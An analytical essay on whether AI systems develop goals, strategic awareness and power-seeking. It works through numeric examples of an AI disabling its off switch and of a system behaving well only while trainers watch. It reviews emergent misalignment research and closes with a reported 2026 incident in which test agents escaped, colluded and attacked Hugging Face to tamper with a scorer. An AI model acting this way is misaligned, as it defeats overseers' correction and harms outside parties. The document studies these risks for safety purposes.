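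By these definitions, a thermostat does not plan. AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo do plan, but AlphaGo has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thought the self-driving cars of the time lacked it too, because as he understood them, they combined route planning on a map with short-term traffic predictions, and neither was broad enough to count as strategic awareness.

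His definitions require that we can predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a planner, as we can with someone arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco. The system doesn't need an explicit formula for its objective or to plan all the time, and even one that only answers questions could qualify. A system that writes a good business plan on request does not qualify unless it chose those words to promote some objective of its own.

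Hadshar lists a related precondition, situational awareness, which means that a system correctly represents that it is an AI system and whether it is in training or in use.

The system must also be able to combine the goal with what it knows, which it can do with a represented goal but not with a habit. Abel and Ho add that goals can be combined with one another. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon without getting injured will lengthen practice runs gradually, and will start stretching on learning that it helps. Similarly, a robot with a represented goal of fetching coffee could learn that a certain button turns it off and conclude that it should keep people away from the button, even if its training never rewarded this. A robot with only a habit of rolling to the kitchen could learn the same fact without changing its behavior.

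Goals combine differently from behaviours. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows two routes to a big cheese, collecting a small blue cheese on one and a small pink cheese on the other. Combining the two goals would lead the rat to collect all three cheeses, but averaging the two routes might send it straight to the big one, missing both small ones. Designers face the same problem when they want a system both to finish its work and to stop when told, because a habit of stopping learned in familiar situations may not carry over to new ones, whereas a goal of stopping would.

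### The off switch

A system might disable its off switch because doing so raises its expected score. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 by the system's own objective, there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first, and disabling the switch lowers the score by 1, perhaps because it takes time. If the system leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it disables the switch first, its score is 10 − 1 = 9. A system that chooses the action with the higher expected score will disable the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

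A chess program whose model contains only pieces and squares cannot make this comparison. Someone may switch it off, which will stop it from winning, but neither fact appears in any position it evaluates.

Disabling the switch is worthwhile only if the value lost by doing so is less than the chance of being switched off multiplied by the value at stake. Here that product is 2. The system would do better to leave the switch alone if disabling it meant losing 3, or if it meant losing 1 but the chance of being switched off was only 5%.

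The limit rises quickly if the goal covers more than one task. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a permanent switch-off before each task, and disabling the switch once protects all of them:

| Tasks the goal covers | Expected value with the switch working | Value with the switch disabled, before the cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 20 | 5.6 |
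| 5 | 26.9 | 50 | 23.1 |
| 10 | 35.7 | 100 | 64.3 |

A system could also learn to disable a switch without having a concept of one. If its training environment included the switch, runs in which it happened to disable the switch would earn 9 and the others 8 on average, and reinforcement learning could make disabling it a habit. That would be a real problem, but designers would have a good chance of noticing it during training, and the habit might not carry over to a different kind of switch. A system that had the concept could work out the benefit of disabling a switch the first time it came across one.

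Designers could try to deter a system from seeking power by penalising every attempt. Ngo and colleagues warn that this may not work, because gaining power often produces results that trainers reward. Penalising the attempts that trainers notice could also favour attempts that are harder to detect.

Uncertainty about what people want may be a better remedy. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever a person wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 10% chance of doing 20 points of harm. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points. If the robot leaves its off switch working, and the person uses it only when the plan is harmful, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9 points.

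This robot has a reason to keep its switch working. The reason disappears if the robot becomes certain that its plan is good, because it then expects no benefit from being stopped. It also disappears if the person makes too many mistakes. With these numbers, if the person would stop more than about 22% of good plans, the robot would do better to go ahead regardless.

### How far the goal reaches

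Russell summarizes the argument for self-preservation as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Ngo and colleagues quote this and add that survival would be useful to a system with that goal only until it had fetched the coffee. They are more concerned about broadly scoped goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations.

A robot whose only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee has no reason to resist being switched off after the delivery. Before then, drastic precautions against shutdown are unlikely to be worthwhile, as long as they have some downside under the robot's own objective. If disabling every switch in the building had no such downside, even a tiny chance of interruption would be reason enough to do it.

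The scope of a goal also affects whether a system has a reason to hide it. Ngo and colleagues describe two policies with the same wrong goal, one that considers only the present and one that plans far ahead. Suppose the goal gives 3 points for a job done with a forbidden shortcut and 1 point for a job done properly. Trainers watch the first 10 jobs but not the next 100, and they retrain any system they see taking a shortcut so that it stops pursuing the goal.

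A system that considers only the current job takes the shortcut, and the trainers correct it. A system that considers all 110 jobs can behave well for the 10 jobs the trainers watch, earning 1 on each, and then take the shortcut on the other 100, earning 3 on each. Its total is 310, compared with 3 for taking the shortcut immediately. To do this, it must know that it is in training, what its trainers will do and when they will stop watching. The short-sighted system is much safer, even though it has the same wrong goal, because its mistakes show up while people can still correct them.

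Ngo and colleagues expect some systems to learn broadly scoped goals even if their training tasks are small. One of their examples is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed them in French. They suggest it had learned some general representation of obedience. They also argue that an unrestricted goal may be simpler to represent than a restricted one, so "follow instructions" might be easier to learn than "follow instructions up to a particular time step".

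This reasoning is plausible for a language model, which has concepts of other languages, longer tasks and larger projects that its goal could extend to. It is much weaker for a chess network. If such a network had learned to represent winning, the simplest extension of that goal would cover unfamiliar chess positions. The network has no concept of next year or of the company that owns the computer, so its goal cannot extend to them.

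### What a general agent must know

If a system needs certain knowledge to oppose its designers, we need to know whether it could be competent without that knowledge. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, however its designers built or trained it.

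The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows the current state and has at least two actions. Each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent is given a goal, such as reaching a workshop and then pressing a lever there. A goal can have several steps and offer alternatives, and its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible performance.

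Suppose P is the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain result. Someone who can only give the agent goals and watch what it chooses can then work out an estimate, P̂, whose error has this limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the limit is about 0.24 at a depth of 11, 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.024 at a depth of 1,001.

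The proof makes the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a door opens on 70% of a robot's pushes. The robot succeeds if it turns left and the door then opens at most 6 times in 10 pushes, or if it turns right and the door then opens more than 6 times. Turning right has a 65% chance of success and turning left only 35%, so a good agent turns right. If the dividing line is 7 instead of 6, turning left has a 62% chance, so a good agent turns left. An observer can infer from where the choice changes that the door opens about 70% of the time.

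Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the estimates still had a low average error as long as the agents did well on average.

The paper's second theorem concerns agents that pursue only immediate results. Even an agent that is perfect at reaching goals in the next step need not have learned the environment's probabilities, because it can know which action is most likely to work without knowing how likely that action is to work. Nobody could work out even part of those probabilities from the agent's choices.

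*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they cannot fully observe. These agents also need a world model, but the guarantee is weaker. For a 50% event, a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 201, the largest possible error rises from about 0.05 to 0.08. The extension requires δ to be below 0.5, because otherwise an agent could choose between the two goals at random, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also proved that the result holds for agents that don't randomise even if they are good only at goals with two alternatives, which are a much smaller set.

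Surprisingly, the extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. It needs to know the relevant probability only for that first choice. The result might not hold if delay were penalized.

The theorems in both papers show that a general agent must have a world model, but they don't show that narrow systems lack one. The Sokoban network, for example, is narrow and has a partial world model. The theorems also don't show that a system with a world model will acquire a goal. The agents in them receive their goals from outside, and the observer has to know those goals to work out the model. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

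The "world" in these results can also be very small. An agent that could achieve any goal on a chessboard, such as getting all four knights into the corners, would have to model how the pieces move but not the power supply. An agent that reliably achieves long-term goals in an office where people often switch machines off would have to model what the switches do. Its designers could not remove that information without making the agent worse at achieving those goals.

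Rare events are an exception. If the chance of being switched off at some point is 1%, the error limit at a depth of 101 is about 1.5 percentage points, larger than the probability itself. An agent could meet the theorem's standard without having learned that it is ever switched off.

### Abstraction without strategic awareness

A system can be good at abstraction without representing people or off switches. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained a network with only 7 million parameters on these puzzles. The network drafts an answer, then revises it repeatedly. It solved about 45% of the test puzzles in the first version of ARC, more than some language models thousands of times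 its size, and about 8% in the harder second version.

The small network's training included the worked examples that come with the test puzzles, so its 45% score may overstate how well it would handle an entirely new rule. General-purpose language models have since scored far higher, but they can represent off switches because their training text describes them, not because they are good at grid puzzles. The small network could reach a perfect score and still represent only coloured squares.

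Unlike such a network, people can use almost any fact in almost any task. McClelland, in *Could the AI of our dreams ever become reality?*, illustrates this with a story about a bridge player with a seemingly easy contract. The player notices that another player, who has seen everyone's cards, is staying to watch. He infers that the hand must be harder than it looks, works out the one thing that could go wrong and changes his plan to allow for it. McClelland contrasts this with AlphaZero, which can beat anyone at chess but knows nothing about anything else. He also describes AlphaGo as having no will of its own.

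The bridge player has an ordinary goal inside the game and uses a fact from outside it, without rebelling against anyone. Language models can now do something similar. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told language models to win at chess against an engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some of the models tampered with the game instead of trying to win by legal moves. The engine was much better at chess, but it could not have done this, because it chooses only among legal moves and does not represent the files that store the game.

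This was specification gaming, since the models pursued the goal the researchers had given them and nobody was trying to stop them. Still, it shows that a system with a narrow task can have a wide range of options. The models' general knowledge and access to the computer gave them options that chess does not include.

A group of systems might also have strategic awareness even if none of its members does. Carlsmith imagines replacing a company's chief executive with several programs. One proposes plans, another predicts how each plan would affect earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into smaller tasks. None of the programs has the goal of increasing the company's earnings, but together they plan how to increase them. The designers intend this result, but they could still misjudge the risk if they examined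 each program separately and concluded that it was too narrow to matter.

### Does opposition need a survival instinct?

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that fear of a machine takeover confuses intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in our ancestors because intelligence helped primates gain social rank. But intelligence doesn't produce the drive any more than horns do, and female Asian elephants are intelligent without having clear hierarchies. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they did not need a survival instinct. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he described intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, which is different from wanting something.

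Omohundro and Russell can accept nearly all of this, because their argument requires only that the system have a goal. Zador and LeCun themselves expect intelligence to serve whatever goals we set for it, and fetching coffee is one such goal.

The two views predict different behaviour. An animal with a survival instinct struggles whether or not it has anything left to do. A machine that values staying on only as a means should allow someone to switch it off after it has finished its task, or when resisting would hurt its goal more than help it. Zador and LeCun are therefore right to reject the idea that a machine will seek power simply because it is intelligent, but they have not shown that it won't do so because power helps it achieve its goal.

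According to Ngo and colleagues, Alex Turner and others proved in 2021 that optimal policies for randomly chosen goals tend to seek power, in the sense of keeping many options open. For example, suppose a system can either be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, staying on is better for three quarters of the possible goals.

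The weakness of this result is that it assumes goals are chosen at random. Training doesn't choose them that way, just as it doesn't choose at random among all the ways of labelling photographs, so we can't conclude that three quarters of trained systems would resist. The result also concerns optimal policies in an environment where being switched off is one of the outcomes, which is not the case for a chess program.

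The critique from Responsible Intelligent Systems relies on that last point. It dismisses the case of a chess algorithm with a wider search space as begging the question. It argues that people who teach chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. The critique is right that the danger in that case comes from what people have added to the chess program, but many designers want systems with a wide range of actions.

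Even the drone would need more than weapons. Unless its chess and targeting programs shared a model, it could not represent killing an opponent as a way to win a game.

### Would an intelligent system know better?

Other critics doubt that a system could be clever enough to overpower people and still pursue a goal that nobody intended. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) considers a machine that is supposed to make people happy and decides to drug them all. He argues that such a machine would know that its reasoning was fallible and that its engineers might have made mistakes. If they protested that it had misunderstood them, it could not coherently ignore this evidence of an error.

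Loosemore traces these scenarios to the assumption that an advanced AI would reason with logical statements and maximise a number attached to an explicit goal, though nobody had built a general intelligence of that kind. He prefers a design in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints. No single badly written goal could dominate such a system, and he counts the world's seven billion people as working examples of it.

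Today's neural networks are closer to his preferred design than to the logical one, so he was right to question that assumption. But the off-switch calculation doesn't require logical statements, and Carlsmith's definition of planning doesn't require an explicit objective function. People also resist attempts to stop them from doing what they care about, so they are poor evidence that this kind of mind would not resist.

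His argument about fallibility confuses errors about facts with differences in goals. A system that wants to do what its engineers want should treat their protest as evidence that it has made a mistake, as the uncertain robot in the off-switch game does. A system with some other goal can believe everything the engineers tell it about their intentions and still pursue its own goal. Similarly, people who use contraception may know that evolution selected sexual desire because it led to children, but knowing this doesn't oblige them to want children.

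The worry about grade 3 is that a system might understand an instruction but have a different goal. This also answers Pinker's doubt that a system could be brilliant enough to take control of the world but foolish enough to misunderstand a simple instruction.

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2022) argues that the usual argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two different senses. That argument combines the claim that AI will surpass human intelligence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Surpassing human intelligence in general would include thinking about which goals are worth pursuing, and a system that could do this might abandon a harmful goal. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at achieving goals one already has,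 but a system with only that skill may not be capable of a takeover.

Instrumental intelligence can include detailed knowledge of people, computers and off switches, because such knowledge helps a system achieve its goals, without including any tendency to evaluate whether those goals are good. A system that did evaluate its goals would need a standard for doing so, and it might use the values it already had. Müller and Cannon's argument gives us reason to doubt that a very intelligent system must keep a foolish goal, but not much reason to expect that it would adopt its designers' goals instead.

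### Goals that come from the designers

Jonas objected that a machine serves purposes without having any of its own. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, accepts something close to this but argues that instrumental goals can still arise. Aristotle distinguished living things, whose ends come from within, from artefacts, whose ends come from the people who make and use them. An end from either source makes certain conditions necessary, as a saw must be made of something hard to cut wood. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity, and Fourie applies it to AI systems that pursue an imposed end over a long period. Such an end may require resources and continued operation, so Fourie concludes that a tendency to secure them is part of the system's structure and not a malfunction.

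Fourie also allows that behaviour can look like an instrumental goal merely by coincidence. Suppose a maintenance script restarts a chess server whenever it stops. The server will be hard to shut down, even though neither the script nor the chess program represents anyone who wants to shut it down.

This account explains how a goal that people impose could lead to behaviour they don't want, but not when that will happen. AlphaZero needs electricity to play chess as much as the chess robot does, yet it does nothing to secure its supply. A necessary condition affects what a system does only if the system represents it or training has rewarded actions that happen to secure it.

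Fourie concludes that we should manage instrumental goals as features of advanced AI instead of trying to eliminate them as failures. This is reasonable advice for a general agent, which may need to know a lot about people and machines to do its job. It is too pessimistic for a chess engine, because its designers can exclude the off switch from its observations and actions without making it worse at chess.

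## Does a system built for one task stay narrow?

Excluding the off switch protects a chess engine's designers only while the engine does nothing but play chess. Training on a single narrow objective can produce a network that is competent at many tasks. A little further training on one task can change how a general network behaves on others. And people can connect a program that only gives answers to software that acts on those answers.

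### One repeated prediction

In pretraining, the first phase of its training, a language model repeats one task, assigning a probability to every piece of text that could come next in a passage. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the piece that actually came next. This loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. Training reduces it by gradient descent.

Suppose the passage is a pupil's homework, and the model has reached "17 + 25 =". Its loss depends on what it can do:

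| What the model can do | Probability it gives to 42 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expect some two-digit number | 1/90 | 4.50 |
| Expect an even one, since both numbers are odd | 1/45 | 3.81 |
| Add | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A model trained to predict text has a higher loss on every sum in that text if it can't add, even though its objective doesn't mention arithmetic. It will also predict the next move of a published chess game better if it keeps track of the pieces, and the reply to a rude letter better if it has some idea of how people take offence. Text describes nearly everything people know about, so almost any knowledge lowers the loss somewhere. But a model won't necessarily acquire every ability that would help. If the same few sums keep appearing, for example, memorising them may be easier than learning to add.

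There is good evidence that models trained to predict text can form internal representations of what the text describes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reviews several examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello, and it developed a representation of the board that affected its predictions. Models trained on ordinary text represent places and dates, and some select a later word before producing the words that lead up to it.

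Having a world model of this kind is different from having a goal. To predict a chess player's moves, a model may need to represent the player's aim of winning. But if the player is weak, the model should predict weak moves, which a system trying to win would avoid. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a model that can predict what someone with a goal would do next can also imitate that person. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern discusses the worry that a system meant only to give information might make its own plans and act on them. He had thought this mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model, imitated agents after training only on prediction.

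### Looking for a goal in a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* tested whether a language model given a goal really pursues it. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move through mazes to a goal square. The model saw each maze's full layout as text and chose one move at a time. It made ten attempts at each of 300 mazes, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to dense walls.

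On the smallest mazes, 97.3% of the model's moves were on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% on the largest. All of its moves were correct on open floors, but only 66.6% were correct in the densest mazes. Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no detectable difference, so the model was not relying on a habit like that of the simulated mouse that always ran to one corner.

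The researchers then added a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the now-useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, the model collected a useless key placed on one of them in 67.3% of runs.

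Langosco and colleagues' agents also collected keys they didn't need, but they had trained in a game where keys led to reward. The researchers who tested GPT-OSS-20B suspect it was drawn to keys because it learned in training to associate them with progress in a game. If so, training on text had left a small preference that interfered with the goal in the instructions.

The researchers also used a probe to recover the model's map of the maze from its activations before it began to reason. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. Even in the largest mazes, it placed the player and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average, though it recovered the walls much less accurately. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the recovered map. This suggests that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate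 picture of the maze, and that it was still trying to reach the goal.

Chance may explain part of that figure, since only four moves are possible and often two of them lead towards the goal. Overall, the real maze also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the recovered map did.

The activations also held traces of plans. From activations recorded before the model reasoned, a second probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. After reasoning, the activations held more information about the next move and less about the layout of the maze. But copying in activations from a run with a different goal position changed the model's moves only when the researchers did it in every layer at once. The evidence that the model uses these plans is therefore weaker than for the Sokoban network, where editing a plan in one layer redirected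 the player.

The model's goal in these tests came from its instructions and would have changed with them. The results therefore show that a text predictor can pursue a goal competently, but apart from the weak attraction to keys, they reveal little about any lasting goals that training may have left in it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on examples of one task. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. *Nature* later published a version of their paper.

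Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model then behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for computer code and answers that each contained an unlabeled security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code. But when the researchers asked about its wishes or philosophical views, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. It also suggested that someone tired of her husband should poison him.

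The model gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Betley and colleagues compared it with several other models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two of these comparisons, one with a model trained on secure code and one with a model trained on insecure code presented as educational.

| Further training | Malicious answers to unrelated questions |
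|---|---|
| Insecure code with no explanation | 20% of answers on selected questions, 5.9% on a larger set |
| Secure code | No such effect |
| Insecure code presented as educational | No such effect |
| Training to stop refusing harmful requests | Much less frequent on harmless questions |
| None | Almost never |

The educational version is the most informative, because the answers still contained insecure code. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever is giving it. Hiding a security flaw in code for someone who asked for ordinary help is a hostile act, and the model may have learned something about hostility as well as about code. The model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, so it had not simply lost its safety training.

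Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. It was weaker in the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked to answer in code. Other companies' models also showed it.

OpenAI researchers reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each kind of wrong advice produced broad misalignment, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. After training on bad car advice, for instance, the model's suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

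Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer and had no malicious examples to copy. Rewarding wrong answers still produced broad misalignment in many subjects. They suggested that training had activated a representation the model already had. They found a pattern of activations in GPT-4o that they called a toxic persona. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Fine-tuning on about 200 good examples also reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

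This could not happen to a chess network, because it has no representation of poisoning or enslaving humanity that training could strengthen. The finding also does not show that the fine-tuned models had a represented goal of harming people. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the original finding, pointed out that the model is not coherent, since it sometimes gives a nice response and sometimes a malicious one. A system that steadily pursued harm would be more consistently malicious, or would hide its malice. But designers who tested only the code the model wrote would have missed the change in its answers about marriage.

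### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Training changed more than the one behaviour the designers wanted to change, apparently because a model reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one. Soligo and colleagues showed this by comparing how efficient and stable each solution is, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026).

An invented example shows how this might work. Suppose a model can learn to give bad medical advice by moving one general tendency, "give harmful answers", by 3 units. To give bad advice only about medicine, it must make the same change and also learn one exception covering all other subjects, which takes a separate change of 4 units. If the size of a change is the sum of the squares, the general solution has size 9 and the narrow one has size 9 + 16 = 25. Training starts from the existing parameters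 and improves them in small steps, so it will tend to find the smaller change first. Both solutions fit the medical examples equally well, so learning the exception after that would not improve the fit.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice many times, varying how fast it learned. They found no run that learned the advice just as well but behaved clearly better elsewhere. This is limited evidence because, as they note, all the runs may have reached the same solution.

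The effect is more predictable and less uniform than the early reports suggested. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed that they could predict where it would appear. For each of 822 ordinary questions that a model could answer harmfully, they measured the distance between the original model's activations and its average activations for the fine-tuning questions. After fine-tuning, the model tended to answer the closer questions more harmfully. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

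The form of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as small programs that returned the same advice, and insecure code as conversational advice. Across their tests, these changes cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

They also dispute the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a generally evil character. When they told models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the harmfulness of the answers had almost no correlation with distance on average (−0.08), but the correlation was −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another. Their stronger evidence comes from a test on a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the direction linked to misalignment reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. If both kinds of training had strengthened the same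 evil character, removing either direction should have reduced misaligned answers.

Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but this depended largely on the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six fairly small models on an even mix of harmful advice and ordinary conversations. Only one became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. Mixing in ordinary data may limit misalignment because it penalises changes that spread to all of a model's behaviour.

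Training on harmless-looking data can also have effects beyond the intended task. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a finding that training on outdated names for birds can shift the identity a model seems to adopt. A company that fine-tunes a general model on one task should therefore test it on others, even if the training data seems safe.

### Can a tool stay a tool?

A system can also stop being narrow because of what people connect it to. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for keeping AI systems as tools. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, which warned about superhuman AI and, he thought, assumed that such AI would be an agent.

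Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, used Google Maps as an example of a tool rather than an agent. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can ask for another. It has no reason to trick anyone into accepting its suggestion. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that most software keeps these two steps separate, so programmers can choose the safer option of having even a very intelligent system explain its results rather than act on them.

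Stuart Armstrong replied in *Tools want to become agents* that when someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, since the tool is one of the resources its owner can use. For example, if a tool estimated that a new warehouse would raise a firm's profits by 6% and that letting the tool run the firm would raise them by 9%, it would rank the second plan higher.

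The tool in this example only ranks plans, so the word "want" in Armstrong's title is misleading. But the tool does have to represent itself as something that could run a firm. One of his commenters objected that Google Maps doesn't give you the route to Timbuktu when you ask the way to Tunbridge Wells. That is true of a route planner, which compares only routes, but it is less reassuring about a language model asked for business advice, because its training text describes companies that put software in charge.

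Gwern gave two further reasons to expect agents, the first of which is economic. If a task takes ten minutes and a person spends five of them checking the computer's work, even an infinitely fast computer can only halve the total time. As the computer gets faster, removing the person saves a larger share of the time that remains. Gwern's example is chess played by teams of people and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for errors. Around 2007, players increasingly won because their opponents had overruled the computer or clicked on the wrong square. By the time Gwern wrote, people mostly just prepared the openings.

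His second reason is that agents can learn better. A network that can select the hardest photographs for labelling may learn to recognise birds from fewer examples than one that receives photographs at random. An agent can also do anything a tool can, since it can choose to only report.

The economic argument is strong, and it doesn't depend on machines wanting to act. The argument about learning uses the word "action" very broadly, because Gwern also counts a network's choice of which part of an image to process. That choice may make the network better at its task, but it doesn't give the network a way to affect people.

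Karnofsky's second step is also easy to change. To turn a language model into an agent, programmers write a short loop that prompts the model for its next action, carries out that action, adds the result to the text and prompts the model again. The model still predicts one piece of text at a time. The added instructions do little more than repeat this process, which is relevant to Samuel and Wiener's argument over whether a machine could surpass its instructions.

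### Services and scientists

Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), proposed another way to get general ability without a general agent. He expected it to come from a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a component. Some services would develop new ones. Together, the services could do anything a superhuman agent could, but none would need long-term goals of its own, and people would decide what to use them for.

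His model describes the uses of AI better than it describes the systems. Companies sell separate services for translation, programming and customer support, but one general model can provide all of them under different instructions. Such a service, like the parcel assistant, is narrow because of its instructions and what it can access, and a person can quickly change either.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that might know a great deal but would have no goals. One part of the system generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system is meant to explain the world without trying to change it or please anyone.

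They suggested using the Scientist AI to guard other systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if this was too high. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, the program would allow an action with a 1 in 5,000 chance of harm but block one with a 1 in 50 chance. This partly answers Gwern's economic argument, because companies could keep their agents.

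The usual objections to tools still apply to the Scientist AI. Someone could list a hundred actions, ask it how likely each one is to achieve some goal, and carry out the one most likely to succeed. The resulting system would be an agent, even though the Scientist AI itself had not changed. To judge plans made by a capable agent, the Scientist AI would also need to know about people, computers and off switches. Its safety would then depend entirely on its having no goal that this knowledge could help it pursue.

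Whether training can produce a system that stays narrow is an open question. A model that learns to predict what people write also learns to imitate people who have goals. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a system that explains why someone said something instead of imitating them. Krueger and colleagues also showed in simulations that even a predictor may come to influence what it predicts if the training procedure selects for that.

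### Many parts with one direction

A group of programs can plan even if none of its members does, as in Carlsmith's imaginary company, where several programs replace the chief executive. A group of narrow services could also drift in a direction that nobody planned.

Suppose a company has one program that proposes plans and another that rejects risky ones, and each month it keeps the versions that earned it the most. Out of 100 plans, a strict checker rejects 20 and a lenient one rejects 5. Every plan that goes ahead earns 1 unit in its first month, and the bad ones cause damage only a year later. The company earns 80 units in the first month with the strict checker and 95 with the lenient one, so it keeps the lenient one. After enough rounds of this selection, hardly any checking will be left, although none of the programs has the goal of weakening it.

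This is goal-directed only in the weak sense. The company's owners could reverse it by judging the checkers on damage instead of earnings, and no program would resist. For the whole system to oppose the owners, one part would have to predict what they were about to do and another would have to act on that prediction. Narrow parts could supply both abilities if people connected them that way. General models are a quicker route to such a system because each already has much of the ability it needs.

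### The agents that left their test

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a bounded set of computer-security tasks went outside the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents had been trying to do. Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

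These were general models with a narrow task. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI used internally, and about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. About 1,200 agents, each meant to work in its own closed environment, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of the agents joined.

The investigators read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for computing resources and login details to share. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

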